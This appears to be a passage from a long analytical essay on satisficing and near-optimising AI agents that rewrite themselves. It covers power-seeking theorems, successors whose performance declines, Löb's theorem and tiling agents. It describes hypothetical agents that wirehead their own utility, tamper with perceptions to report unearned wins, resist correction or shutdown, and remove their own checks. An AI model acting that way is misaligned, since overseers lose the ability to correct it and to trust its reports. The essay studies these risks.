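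One commenter asked why the agent would do any of these other things unless it gained utility from them. Armstrong's satisficer needs no reason for an act beyond reaching the 0.5, and it neither gains nor loses utility from the cream cheese. It differs from a person who would rather write fan fiction and makes just enough paperclips to keep their job. That person is trading one goal against another, which makes them a maximiser with a more complicated utility function.

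Armstrong supported the claim about unrelated goals with a quick argument that, generally, for any utility function v, either v or −v will result in the button being pressed. This is true if the agent's only choice is whether to press, because pressing then has higher utility than not pressing under either v or −v, unless the two acts have equal utility under v.

The argument that either a maximiser of v or a maximiser of −v will press the button can fail when there are three acts. If v gives 2 to waiting, 1 to pressing the button and 0 to smashing it, a maximiser of v waits and a maximiser of −v smashes the button. The argument works only if pressing ranks first or last under v. If there are n acts and only one is acceptable, that act ranks first or last in 2/n of all strict rankings, which is two-thirds for three acts and one in fifty for a hundred.

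A more charitable reading assumes that pressing the button doesn't interfere with anything else. Suppose v gives the press a value that adds to the value of everything else the agent does. A maximiser of v will press if that value is positive, and a maximiser of −v will press if it is negative. Armstrong may have meant something like this, since an agent that maximises cream cheese could presumably take a moment to press a button.

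The satisficer doesn't need the argument, because it can press the button first and change its goal afterwards. In the model of Everitt and colleagues, an agent chooses an act together with its next policy. "Press the button, then follow policy π" meets the target for any π that can't undo the gain. Armstrong's u counts the paperclips that the agent builds, so a successor couldn't undo the gain even by melting the paperclip down. The satisficer can therefore accept a maximiser of any goal v once it has pressed the button.

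### How little a target rules out

Suppose a successor will choose once among four options, worth 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the satisficer, whose target is 1. The successor maximises its own goal, which ranks the four options without ties. There are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 possible rankings, and each option comes top in six of them. The satisficer rejects only the six rankings that put the option worth 0 on top and accepts the other 18.

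One of the 18 acceptable orders is the satisficer's own, 3 > 2 > 1 > 0. Another is 1 > 0 > 2 > 3, which reverses five of the six pairwise comparisons. It is acceptable because an agent maximising it will take the option worth 1, and the ranking of the other three never affects that choice.

| Target | Acceptable options | Acceptable rankings, out of 24 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 24 |
| 1 | 3 | 18 |
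| 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 3 | 1 | 6 |

The bottom row also shows what a maximiser of U would accept. Even a maximiser accepts six rankings here, not just its own, because on a single menu any successor that ranks the best option first does as well as a faithful copy.

With a longer future, more of a successor's ranking affects the outcome, but that doesn't always make the satisficer stricter. Suppose the successor will instead face two of the four options, drawn at random. It takes its favourite in three of the six possible pairs, its second choice in two and its third choice in one. With a target of 1, the satisficer now accepts 20 of the 24 rankings. The nearly opposite ranking, 1 > 0 > 2 > 3, fails with an average of 5/6. But 0 > 3 > 2 > 1 passes with an average of 8/6, even though a successor with that ranking takes the worthless option whenever it is available.

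Two features of satisficing explain this tolerance, and *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad 2022) illustrates both with hotel rooms. A traveller who will pay up to $150 a night is indifferent between rooms at $149, $100 and $1. If the traveller's aspirations don't include a rewards programme, they are also indifferent to whether the hotel has one. The first feature lets a satisficer accept successors that barely meet its target, and the second lets it accept the cream cheese, which isn't part of u. Maximisers are equally indifferent to whatever their utility function omits, but they accept only the best option, whereas a great many options can meet a satisficer's target.

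The rule permits 18 of the 24 rankings, but the chance that a satisficer will adopt a strange successor depends on how the agent breaks ties.

### A satisficer that chooses at random

Alex Turner built a tie-breaking rule into his definition. He argued in a forum post of November 2021 that satisficers tend to seek power, and Turner and Tadepalli, in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), set out the general theory. Their satisficer chooses at random, with equal probability, among all the options whose expected utility meets the target. Its probability of choosing something from a set X is therefore

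(number of acceptable options in X) / (number of acceptable options altogether)

or zero if nothing is acceptable.

Turner and Tadepalli's main example comes from the video game Pac-Man, in which Pac-Man moves through a maze and avoids ghosts. If he goes left, a ghost kills him at once. If he goes right, he survives and can end up with either a cherry or an apple. Turner and Tadepalli count survival as seeking power because it keeps more outcomes open. They consider all six ways of assigning the utilities 10, 5 and 0 to the three outcomes.

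With a target of 3, Turner and Tadepalli find that two of the six goals favour survival, because they make the ghost worth 0 and leave only the fruits acceptable. Under the other four goals, the ghost and one fruit are acceptable and the satisficer picks each half the time, so no goal makes death more likely than survival. For a maximiser, four goals favour survival and two favour death.

The tally changes with the target, though not in the direction one might expect from a more modest agent.

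| Target | Goals that favour survival | Ties | Goals that favour the ghost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| 8 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

At a threshold of 8, only the outcome worth 10 is acceptable, so the satisficer acts exactly as a maximiser would. At a threshold of 0, every outcome is acceptable, and a random choice picks a fruit with probability two-thirds whatever the goal. Averaged over the six goals, the probability of survival is two-thirds in every row. The same average holds for any rule that ignores the outcomes' names and always picks an outcome, because each outcome is worth 10, 5 and 0 equally often across the six goals. The result therefore doesn't depend on how hard an agent optimises. Turner and Tadepalli prove the same kind of tendency for agents that minimise utility.

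The general theorem compares a smaller set of options, A, with a larger one, B, that contains n copies of A. The values of any utility function can be rearranged among the outcomes. Of all these rearrangements, those that make the agent more likely to choose from B than from A are at least n times as numerous as those that do the opposite. Rearrangements that make the two equally likely count for neither side.

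The proof for the Pac-Man case starts with a goal that makes the ghost likelier than the two fruits together. Swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry also swaps their probabilities, because a satisficer's choice depends only on the utilities. The fruits together are now likelier than the ghost. Swapping the ghost with the apple instead gives a second goal of this kind. Each goal that favours the ghost therefore yields two that favour survival, and no two ghost-favouring goals yield the same survival-favouring goal.

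Turner and Tadepalli call a decision rule retargetable if changing its goal in this way redirects its choice. The theorem applies only to retargetable rules. An agent that always runs into the ghost, whatever its utility function, isn't retargetable and has no tendency to survive.

"Contains n copies" is also a stronger condition than "has n times as many options". There must be n swaps of outcomes that each turn A into a part of B and leave the other copies and the whole menu unchanged. Suppose survival offers Pac-Man only two gambles, a 70% chance of the cherry with a 30% chance of the apple, or the reverse. There are still two options on the right and one on the left, but no swap of outcomes turns the certain ghost into a gamble. If each goal assigns the values 10, 9 and 0 to the three outcomes in a different order, and the target is 8, the satisficer picks the ghost under four of the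 six goals.

Where the conditions hold, the theorem covers every rule that depends only on the options' expected utilities, so the doubly bounded satisficer has the same tendency. The theorem also suggests that if far more acceptable successors keep running than press the button and stop, a satisficer that breaks ties at random will probably adopt one that keeps running.

### Is a count of goals a probability?

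Turner took the theorem as a reason to think alignment is hard. If most of the outcomes in B are bad, there are at least n ways for things to go wrong for every way they could go right, and n was about 10¹⁸² in one of his toy examples. He reasoned that when there are more ways to make a mistake, it is more likely, in advance, that someone has made one.

The theorem gives every rearrangement of a utility function the same weight, but it doesn't show that designers or training processes are equally likely to produce each one. A commenter on Turner's post pointed out that people tend to specify natural utility functions, such as continuous ones with few parameters, whereas the approach assumes a set of functions that includes all their rearrangements. Turner agreed that this was a limitation. Turner and Tadepalli say that their results don't prove that anyone will build agents that seek power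 over the world, and they label the step from a system's training reward to its eventual goals as speculation.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, takes the objection further. He criticises an earlier theorem by Turner and others about maximisers, which relies on the same kind of counting. Thorstad imagines that he can either help an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, or rob her, which he values at −100. If the two values were swapped, he would rob her. But he could not easily have had the swapped values, and it is no accident that he lacks them. If he could also blackmail or murder her, most rearrangements of his values would favour a crime, but he would be hardly any more likely to commit one.

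He also shows that counting states can support doubtful conclusions. He replaces the single state in which an agent is switched off with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that most goals favour going there. If agents really would go, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If a sensible agent would instead notice that the states in Dreamland are much alike, the number of states is not a good guide to what the agent would do.

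Thorstad's objection is a good reason not to read the count as a probability. He also claims, more optimistically, that an intelligent agent trained in reasonably good conditions would reliably come to prefer its own shutdown to disempowering humanity. This separate claim depends on how well such training works, and he argues for it mostly by analogy with people.

It also applies poorly to a satisficer's successors. Thorstad's robber is unlikely because upbringing and moral learning shape a person's values. Training might shape a satisficer's U in the same way, but it need not have shaped the goal v of a successor that the satisficer writes for itself. Any v that meets the target is acceptable, and the tie-breaking rule determines which one is chosen. If training had given the satisficer a sensible way to break ties, the successor might well be sensible too, but Turner's definition breaks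 ties uniformly at random, which does not favor sensible successors.

Dreamland becomes a practical problem for an agent that does choose at random. If the acceptable successors are one button presser and one u-maximiser, the satisficer picks each with probability one half. If the list instead contains 99 versions of the button presser that differ only in their code comments, the probability of picking a button presser rises to 99%, even though all 99 behave identically. The satisficer's behaviour therefore depends on how someone has divided up its options, which neither its target nor its utility function determines.

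### The same complaint in ethics

Moral philosophers have had a similar debate about satisficing since the 1980s. Standard consequentialism requires people to bring about the best outcome they can, which seems to forbid buying a spare pair of shoes. Michael Slote proposed in 1984 that an act is right if its consequences are good enough. In *Satisficers Still Get Away with Murder!*, Slater (2023) recounts the objection that led most philosophers to reject Slote's proposal.

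Tim Mulgan gives an example in which a trolley with ten people on board is heading for a cliff. You could stop it by pushing a heavy sandbag onto the track, or by shooting Bob, a bystander, so that his body falls in front of it. If you shoot him, ten of the eleven people survive, which is a little over 90% of the possible good if each life counts equally. A theory that requires only 90% of the best outcome therefore permits the murder. Unlike a fixed target, this threshold depends on the best option available, but it equally ignores differences between outcomes that meet it. Raising the threshold far enough would make shooting Bob wrong, but a theory that did this in every case would be nearly as demanding as the maximizing theory it was meant to replace. Ben Bradley describes the fault as the gratuitous prevention of goodness.

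Chappell (2017) replies that a worse act is permissible only if it relieves the agent of an unacceptable burden, so that the loss of good is no longer gratuitous. Slater formulates this view as two conditions. The act must do at least as much good as the agent could do with some required amount of effort. If the agent makes more effort than required, the act must also do as much good as possible with the effort made. If shooting Bob and pushing the sandbag are equally hard, the second condition rules out shooting Bob.

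The second condition also deals with a case of Joe Horton's. A building is about to collapse on two children. You can do nothing, save one child and lose your arms, or save both and lose your arms. It seems nobody could demand such a sacrifice, so doing nothing is permissible. But if you go in, you must save both.

Slater answers by making the best option very slightly harder. Suppose the second child has a cold, and you would catch it. Saving both children now takes a little more effort than saving one, so the two acts are at different levels of effort, and saving only one becomes permissible. The same method shows that the theory permits much worse acts, such as a murder that takes five units of effort and does a little good, when the other options are doing nothing, which is permissible, and a harmless act that takes slightly more effort and does a thousand times as much good.

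He then tries to repair the view and finds a problem with each repair.

Suppose an act must be the best available at roughly the same level of effort. Suppose also that giving anything from £50 to £99 feels about equally hard, that £50 saves one child, that each further pound buys a small benefit such as toys or clothes, and that £100 saves two children. Someone who planned to give £50 must then give £99, but needn't add the pound that would save a second child. If the donor has to consider slightly harder options after each increase, the demands can rise indefinitely, which satisficing was supposed to prevent.

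A looser version forbids an act only if a similar amount of effort would do significantly more good. If "significantly" means by a large proportion, Bob's act is permitted when there are ten people on the trolley, but perhaps not when there are a thousand. If it means by a fixed amount, such as one life, then a generous donor who can always save another life for a few dollars more must keep giving, while someone who does the bare minimum does nothing wrong.

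The most promising repair compares the extra good with the extra effort it takes. Slater's counterexample is a person who hates Bob so much that walking away from the gun and towards the sandbag would take enormous willpower, which makes the murder permissible. One could instead measure effort by what a typical person would find hard, but that gives up one of the reasons for counting effort, which was the demand an act makes on the agent's own will. Slater admits that a defender might accept the verdict or put it down to a very unusual psychology, but he still regards it as a serious problem.

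A moral theory that permits a murder doesn't make anyone commit it, and most people have plenty of other reasons not to shoot Bob. But in the simple models, a satisficing machine chooses using only its target and its tie-breaking rule.

The effort-based reply would be a poor remedy for such a machine. Bob's enemy may do something terrible because it is easy for her, and Armstrong's original worry was that becoming a maximiser might be the easiest way to reach a target. Chappell's second condition, applied to U, makes the problem worse. Suppose the machine makes slightly more than the required effort, just enough to change one line of its code. It must then get as much expected U as it can with that effort. Unless the successor's later work counts as the machine's own effort, the best option is probably to turn itself into a maximiser, so the rule requires a change that the plain target only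 allowed.

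## How far can behaviour decline if each choice need only be nearly the best?

A maximiser that can rewrite itself will later perform as well as if it had never changed, provided that it values its future in the right way. Everitt and colleagues proved this for an agent that never makes a mistake, but Tětek and colleagues found that the guarantee fails when the agent can make small errors. An agent whose first choice is almost perfect by its own standard can hand control to successors that eventually achieve nothing. A satisficer usually tolerates much larger shortfalls, so it can reach that point much sooner.

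### Three ways to value the future

The value of an act and a next policy is the discounted utility the agent expects from then on. It depends on whether the agent's forecast is realistic or ignorant, and on which utility function scores the later steps, since the agent may have changed its goals by then. Everitt and colleagues compare three kinds of agent.

| Agent | Utility function that scores later steps | Policy assumed to act later | Attitude to self-modification |
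|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have by then | Either | Seeks it |
| Ignorant | The present one | The present one | Indifferent |
| Realistic | The present one | The newly installed one | Avoids harmful changes |

The chess program's best move, if it is a hedonistic agent, is the command that sets its own utility to 1 forever. After the change, every position scores 1, including lost ones, and the discounted total is 1/(1 − γ), the highest the model allows. Everitt and colleagues prove that this switch is optimal for any hedonistic agent after any history. The agent's later moves don't affect its score, so it may play anything. In the worst case they describe, the agent acts only to survive and keep receiving its score, and is hard to stop. In a milder case, it is indifferent to being shut down.

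The ignorant agent is indifferent between next policies, so it has no incentive either to damage its own circuits or to avoid damaging them. Designers who assume that an agent's actions can affect only the outside world will typically build this kind of agent.

The realistic agent calculates

value of (act, new policy) = E[u(this step) + γ × (value from the next step on, with the new policy in charge)]

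where u is the present utility function throughout, even if the new policy would pursue something else. A realistic chess program rejects the command because a version of itself that is happy with any position would win fewer games.

Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is nearly a tautology, since these agents maximise the very quantity that measures performance. Their theorem adds that every later policy is good too. Let π₁ be an initial policy that maximises realistic value, let πₜ be the policy in charge at step t, and let Q(h, a) be the value of option a after history h by the original utility function. For every history h that the agent actually reaches,

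Q(h, πₜ(h)) = Q(h, π₁(h))

After any number of rewrites, the current policy achieves the agent's original goal as well as the original policy would have in its place. The agent may still modify itself, perhaps into a version that reaches the same decisions faster.

Suppose the policy in charge at step t chooses optimally, and consider a successor that would choose suboptimally after some perception. The model gives every perception a positive probability, so installing this successor has a strictly lower value than installing π₁. Because the current policy is optimal, it installs a successor that chooses optimally after every perception, and the same argument applies to that successor at the next step.

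A perfect maximiser rejects a successor for any mistake, however small. Even a mistake that would happen a thousand steps away, after a one-in-a-million perception, lowers the value slightly, and that is enough for the maximiser to reject the successor.

An earlier theorem, in Hibbard's *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011), assumed that an agent modifies itself only for a strict gain, because otherwise the effort would be pointless. Everitt and colleagues dropped this assumption and let the agent break ties in any way. This is a modest improvement for a maximiser, but it matters more for a satisficer, because assuming that ties always favour the existing code would have settled most of the question in advance.

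The theorem covers only the path the agent actually follows, so a successor may be set to act badly in situations that never arise. It protects the agent's utility function but not its perceptions, so the chess program might still tamper with the board to report wins it hasn't earned. It also protects the first utility function even if the designers got it wrong, in which case a realistic agent will resist correction. If the designers wanted the utility function to change as the agent learned about human values, the agent may turn itself into one that no longer learns. It may also remove any exploration they built in, since exploring typically lowers expected utility.

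### A small error that grows

Tětek and colleagues define a near-optimiser with the same Q. A policy π is near-optimal after history h if

Q(h, π(h)) ≥ (the highest Q available after h) − ε

Their main theorem requires this only before the first step, when the history is empty. Now take a later step t and compare the policy in charge with the best one available from the same position. The loss is the difference between the two in expected discounted utility, with step t treated as the present. On average over the histories the agent might reach, the loss can be as large as

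min(ε/γᵗ⁻¹, 1/(1 − γ))

The proof starts from an average loss of δ at step t. Discounting makes this loss worth γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start. The agent's first choice fell short of the best by at most ε, and that choice included everything its successors would do. So γᵗ⁻¹δ is at most ε, which means δ is at most ε/γᵗ⁻¹. The bound has a second term because no agent can lose more than all its future utility.

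Suppose γ is 0.99, so that a perfect future is worth 100, and ε is 0.01, or one ten-thousandth of that. The permitted loss is 0.01 at step 1. It doubles about every 69 steps, reaching about 1.5 at step 501 and 31 at step 801. After 917 steps the permitted loss reaches the full 100, so the theorem no longer guarantees anything.

Making the agent more accurate helps little. Dividing ε by ten delays the end of the guarantee by only 229 steps, and dividing it by a million delays it by fewer than 1,400. The discount factor γ matters much more. The less steeply an agent discounts the future, the more slowly its behaviour can decline. If ε stays at one ten-thousandth of the value of a perfect future, the guarantee lasts 88 steps when γ is 0.9 and about 9,200 when γ is 0.999.

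Tětek and colleagues also show that an agent can come very close to this limit. Their environment has a single possible perception and two acts, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The agent moves through a sequence of policies, each of which installs the next. With the numbers above, the first 917 policies choose the valuable act, and all the later ones choose the worthless act. Measured from the start, the value lost by choosing the worthless act is 0.0099, which is within the permitted 0.01. Measured from step 501, the loss is 1.51, just under the limit of 1.52. At step 918, the agent loses all the value it could still have obtained.

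The limit on error could also rise gradually. A near-optimiser that acts perfectly at step 1 can accept a successor whose permitted error is ε/γ, about 1% larger than its own. If each successor does the same, the limit permits any behaviour after 917 generations. *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution* (2024) proposes the opposite arrangement, a higher-level goal that guides a system step by step towards stable goals.

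The limit applies to the average loss, and the loss in an unlucky history can be far larger. In an example from Tětek and colleagues, the agent first sees one of two perceptions, a rare one with probability ε(1 − γ) or a common one otherwise. If its next act is *a*, it gets a utility of 1 at every later step, and if the act is *b*, it gets nothing. For the example to work, the bad successor must choose *b* after the rare perception. The printed version swaps the labels and has it choose *b* after the common one, which would lose almost 99 on average, more than any near-optimiser would accept. With γ at 0.99 and ε at 0.01, the rare perception has a 1 in 10,000 chance of appearing. If it does, the successor loses everything from step 2 on, but the average loss over both perceptions, discounted to the start, is only 0.0099, so the near-optimiser accepts it.

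### Judging once or at every step

If the near-optimiser's standard also holds at a later history, the loss there is at most ε. This follows from the definition, and Tětek and colleagues include it as the second half of their theorem. The decline is possible because the standard applies once, to the whole future in advance, and the successors don't have to meet it when they make their own choices.

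Game theorists have known about this effect for decades. In 1980 Roy Radner studied near-equilibria, in which no player can gain more than ε by changing strategy. He discounted the gain back to the start of the game. *Contemporaneous Perfect Epsilon-Equilibria* (Mailath, Postlewaite and Samuelson, 2003) compares this with a stricter test, which measures the gain when the player would change strategy.

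One of their examples has a single player, who is in much the same position as a self-modifying agent. In each period the player either goes left, which continues the game, or goes right, which ends it with a payoff of −1. The best plan is to go left forever. But with a discount factor of 0.99 and an ε of 0.01, a plan to go right from period 459 onwards passes Radner's test, because a loss of 1 that far away is worth less than 0.01 at the start. Under the stricter test the plan fails for any ε below 1, because in period 459 the loss is immediate and counts in full.

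The same thing happens with two players in a prisoner's dilemma that lasts a known number of rounds. Each player can gain 1 by betraying the other in the last round. If that round is far enough away, the gain is negligible when judged from the start, so a plan to cooperate throughout passes Radner's test. Mutual cooperation is attractive, but this weaker test permits it by giving almost no weight to a real temptation that the players will face in the last round.

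Mailath and colleagues also prove that in a finite game the two tests agree on pure strategies, which involve no randomising, once ε is small enough. This suggests one way to control a near-optimiser with a limited lifespan, which is to set ε below the loss from any single mistake. In the environment with two acts, a mistake at step 500 reduces the value measured from the start by 0.99⁴⁹⁹, or about 0.0066. An ε of 0.005 therefore rules out any mistake by an agent that runs for only 500 steps. In a richer environment, where some mistakes are slight or improbable, ε would have to be much smaller.

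The distinction also clarifies how much of the decline is due to self-modification. Everitt and colleagues show that any self-modifying policy has a counterpart that performs the same acts without ever modifying itself. The counterpart of Tětek and colleagues' declining agent is a single program that works for 917 steps and then stops. It is also near-optimal at the start and declines just as far. Tětek and colleagues state that an agent that can't modify itself keeps its original guarantee, but this is true only if the agent continues to meet the standard at every step. Self-modification gives an agent that does check every choice a way to remove the check.

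### Perfect choosers with wrong information

Tětek and colleagues contrast the near-optimiser with agents that choose perfectly but misunderstand the world or their task. Such an agent maximises the wrong quantity. The theorem of Everitt and colleagues applies to its choices as judged by its own beliefs and goals, so it installs only successors that serve its mistaken aims as well as it would. The most it can lose is therefore the same from step 1,000 on as from step 1 on.

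An agent with a slightly wrong utility function loses fairly little. If its utility is off by up to ε at each step, it loses at most 2ε/(1 − γ), which is 2 out of 100 when ε is 0.01 and γ is 0.99. Suppose one act is really worth 1 and another 0.98, but the agent believes that both are worth 0.99. It may take the worse act every time, losing 0.02 per step and 2 in total. Even if the errors are independent and random rather than worst-case, up or down by 0.01, Tětek and colleagues give an environment in which the expected loss is about 0.5.

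A slightly wrong belief can do much more damage, because errors in probability compound. In an example from Tětek and colleagues, an agent gets utility only until something goes wrong. One act is safe, and the other has a 2% chance of ending that utility for good. An agent that puts the risk at 1% for both acts is never wrong by more than one percentage point, but it may choose the dangerous act every time. It then loses about two-thirds of the value of a perfect future.

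The worst example involves the discount factor. Suppose an agent with γ = 0.99 works for people whose discount factor is 0.999. It can have either full utility for the first 69 steps and nothing afterwards, or nothing for the first 69 steps and full utility from then on. The agent values the first option at slightly more than 50 and the second at slightly less, so it takes the first. The people it works for value the first at about 67 out of 1,000 and the second at about 933.

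So a loss that never grows may still be very large, and a near-optimiser can be the safer agent for a long time. With ε at 0.01 in both cases, the agent that chooses perfectly by the wrong utility function may lose up to 2 points, and the near-optimiser's permitted loss doesn't exceed that until step 529. (The comparison is rough, since one ε limits the error in a whole future and the other limits the error in a single step.) But the error in the utility function is present from the start, when someone can test for it. The declining near-optimiser behaves flawlessly for 917 steps, and no record of its behaviour up to then would reveal the problem.

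Tětek and colleagues also consider all four kinds of error together. The total loss is at most the sum of the separate limits, and it grows over time only if the agent's choices are imperfect. They point out that changing the agent's discount factor can sometimes improve the combined guarantee, since the discount factor affects every term.

### A fixed target

Neither paper discusses an agent with a fixed target, but the same arithmetic applies. Suppose a satisficer has γ = 0.99 and a target of 50, half the value of a perfect future. Full utility for the first n steps is worth 100 × (1 − 0.99ⁿ), which first exceeds 50 at n = 69. The satisficer can therefore accept a successor that works perfectly for 69 steps and then does anything, because utility in this model is never negative and later steps can't reduce the total.

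| Target, out of 100 | Steps of full utility that meet it |
|---|---|
| 50 | 69 |
| 90 | 230 |
| 99 | 459 |
| 99.99 | 917 |

The last row shows the earlier near-optimiser, whose ε of 0.01 is equivalent to a target of 99.99 when a perfect future is available. An ordinary satisficer effectively has a much larger ε, so its guarantee runs out sooner.

A target restricts the agent for longer if it is close to the best that the environment offers. For example, if no act is ever worth more than 0.6, the best possible future is worth 60. The agent must then take the best available act for 179 steps to reach a target of 50.

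The satisficer could equally accept a successor that earns 0.5 at every step forever. This successor also meets the target of 50, and it never declines. Someone watching would prefer the first successor for 69 steps and the second after that, but the satisficer is indifferent between them.

A satisficer that did not modify itself and applied its target afresh at each step would not stop working after 69 steps. At step 70 it would see that idling was worth nothing and look for a plan worth another 50. An agent that chooses a whole policy at the start and never reconsiders it lacks this protection. The policy "work for 69 steps, then idle" is good enough when the agent chooses it, so the agent can stop working without modifying itself. Choosing a whole policy is still the form of satisficing that copes best with Sally's problem, because it spared her the need to rewrite herself in the game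 show.

### Who bears the loss

The declining agent loses almost nothing by its own standard. Tětek and colleagues acknowledge that the decline is harmless if discounted utility is all that anyone cares about, because it happens only when utility hardly counts any more. But the decline harms people who share the agent's utility function and care more than the agent does about the later steps, such as those who will be living with it at step 918.

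Some designers may well include a discount factor only because planning for the distant future takes too much computation, not because they believe the distant future matters less. The agent would then treat a technical convenience as part of its goal. In slides for a talk on the work, Tětek and colleagues blame exponential discounting and call the search for alternatives an important question.

Exponential discounting is hard to replace. It is the only scheme that treats every step alike and keeps an agent's preferences consistent over time, and without any discounting an endless future can have infinite value. Tětek and colleagues suggest studying agents that run for a fixed time with no discounting. If γ is set to 1 in their proof, a near-optimiser's loss at any step counts in full at the start, so the average loss at that step can never exceed ε.

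Discounting makes much less difference to a satisficer. Over 1,000 undiscounted steps, a satisficer with a target of 500 can take 500 perfect steps followed by 500 worthless ones. Discounting lets it stop sooner, but it could already stop early because its target is only half of the possible total.

All of these figures describe the worst that the rules permit. The slides state that such agents "deteriorate exponentially in time", but the paper says that not every near-optimiser will do this badly, and it doesn't estimate how many would. To do this badly, an agent has to choose a policy that works for a while and then stops working, when a policy that keeps working is also acceptable and may be easier to write. Tětek and colleagues defend the focus on the worst case because designers of powerful systems want guarantees. That is a fair reason to study the worst case, but it isn't evidence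 that the worst case is common.

Their model of error is also very simple. It strictly limits the size of each mistake, whereas a real agent might usually make tiny mistakes and occasionally a large one. They suspect that many realistic models would show the same exponential pattern in the long run, but they call this an intuition that needs checking. They also wonder whether an agent that knew it was fallible would be more reluctant to modify itself. In their model this knowledge might not help, because the agent's reasoning about its errors would be subject to the same errors.

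The assumption that the agent can make any change at any time is a smaller weakness than it seems, because the worst policy needs very little of that freedom. A program that can track the date would be enough. Tětek and colleagues add that an agent in a complicated environment might, given enough time, use a limited ability to change itself to gain an almost unlimited one. It could also drift through a long series of small updates that each pass some test.

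The most important assumption is that nobody intervenes. People who saw the agent stop working at step 918 would presumably try to repair it, and if it let them, the loss would last only until the repair was done. Tětek and colleagues leave such correction out of their model and present their result as a reason to study it further. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) formally defines goals that accept updates from outside. It calls a goal recursively corrigible if the goal accepts updates and any agents it gives an incentive to create also have recursively corrigible goals.

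That condition fits a maximiser better than it fits a near-optimiser or a satisficer. A maximiser creates another agent only if doing so is among its best options, so it makes sense to ask what its goal gives it an incentive to create. A satisficer may create an agent without any such incentive, because the result is good enough. Its own goal could therefore meet the definition even if the successor it builds refuses every correction.

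## Can a satisficer tell whether its successor is good enough?

The agents discussed so far knew what a successor would achieve. Sally knew that her later self might take the first prize, and the satisficer with the button knew which programs would press it. A real agent has to work this out from the successor's code. If the successor reasons better than the agent does, the agent can't work through the successor's decisions in advance, because an agent that could do that wouldn't need the successor. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the first agent as having all the power in one sense, because it decides exactly what to build, and the successor as having all the power in another sense, because it is much more intelligent.

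The agent therefore needs a general reason to trust decisions it can't foresee. It might look for a proof that the successor will do well enough, or test it.

### Agents that act on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff (2013), in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI*, studied agents that approve the construction of very similar agents, which approve others in turn, like a repeating pattern of tiles. Their basic agent has a goal G, and it takes an action b when it can prove

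b → G

which means that if it takes the action, it achieves the goal. The agent doesn't compare actions to find the best one. If G is "expected utility is at least c", this is the satisficer's rule with a demand for proof added.

A proof here is a derivation in a fixed formal system S, which consists of axioms and mechanical rules of inference. S includes ordinary arithmetic, which is enough to describe computer programs, including programs that search for proofs in S.

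Suppose the agent considers building a successor with the same goal, the same system and the same rule. It has to prove that building the successor leads to G, and the argument looks easy:

1. The successor will take some action b.
2. It takes an action only if S proves b → G, as the agent can confirm by reading its code.
3. So S proves b → G for the action it takes.
4. So b → G is true, and since the successor does b, it achieves G.

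Step 4 fails. The agent doesn't know which action the successor will take, so it has no particular proof to check. It needs the general principle that whatever S proves is true, and it would have to prove this using only S.

### Löb's theorem

In 1955 the logician Martin Löb proved a theorem that puts this principle out of reach. Write □P for "S proves P". For any statement P,

□(□P → P) → □P

In words, if S proves "if P is provable in S, then P is true", then S proves P. If S proved this implication for every statement P, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1. So a consistent system can't prove in general that what it proves is true.

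Löb's proof uses a sentence ψ that refers to itself: "If S proves this sentence, then P." Assume that S proves □P → P, and reason inside S. Suppose S proves ψ. Then S also proves that it proves ψ, because checking a proof is mechanical. So S proves P, and by the assumption P is true. Therefore, if S proves ψ, then P. This is what ψ states, so S has now proved ψ. S therefore proves that it proves ψ, and P follows.

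The agent can therefore affirm "if S proves b → G, then b → G" only for actions b for which it can prove b → G itself. To approve the successor, it would first have to prove b → G for each action the successor might choose.

This doesn't rule out every successor. A satisficer that demands proof can still approve a program that does nothing but press the button, because it can prove what pressing the button does. It can't approve a successor that will act on proofs of its own in S, and this affects Armstrong's argument as well. He reasoned that a satisficer that knows its target is attainable also knows that a maximiser would attain it. If the maximiser takes whichever option it proves to be best, the satisficer has to trust those proofs, and it is no better placed to do so than it was with a copy of itself. (Yudkowsky and Herreshoff were not replying to Armstrong. The application to his argument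 is an inference.)

An agent can approve a successor that reasons in a weaker system. Let T₀ be ordinary arithmetic, let T₁ add the principle that whatever T₀ proves is true, let T₂ add the same principle about T₁, and so on. An agent that reasons in T₅ can trust a successor that reasons in T₄, which can trust one that reasons in T₃. After five generations, the successor reasons in T₀ and can't approve even a copy of itself. Each of these successors can prove less than its predecessor, whereas each successor of a near-optimiser may perform worse.

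### An error that satisficers avoid

An agent that compares its options can also go wrong because of Löb's theorem. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that can take a $5 or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. It searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the 5, I get x, and if I take the 10, I get y". If it finds a proof in which x is larger than y, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

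Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". Suppose P is provable. The agent will then find the proof and take the $5. That makes the first half of P true, and the second half is true too, because the agent doesn't take the $10 and in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So if P is provable, P is true. The agent can prove this, so by Löb's theorem P is provable. Given enough time to search, the agent takes the $5 because it has proved that taking the $10 gets it $0.

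The same thing could presumably happen when the options are successors. A maximiser might reject an excellent successor because of a proof that installing it yields nothing, even though the proof holds only because the maximiser doesn't install it.

A satisficer that judges one option at a time doesn't make this mistake, because it never relies on a claim about an option it doesn't take. Suppose it has a target of $10 and takes a note only if it can prove "if I take this note, I get at least $10". When it takes a note because of such a proof, the "if" part is true, so the conclusion must also be true, provided that S proves only truths.

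### Ways round the obstacle

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff found two constructions in which the agents don't run out of levels. Weaver (2013), in *Paradoxes of Rational Agency and Formal Systems That Verify Their Own Soundness*, summarises them as infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's power to prove things falls below a minimum fixed at the start. He considers the constructions clever but nonstandard, and suspects that any solution to the problem as Yudkowsky and Herreshoff posed it will also be nonstandard. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff regard the underlying puzzle as only partly solved.

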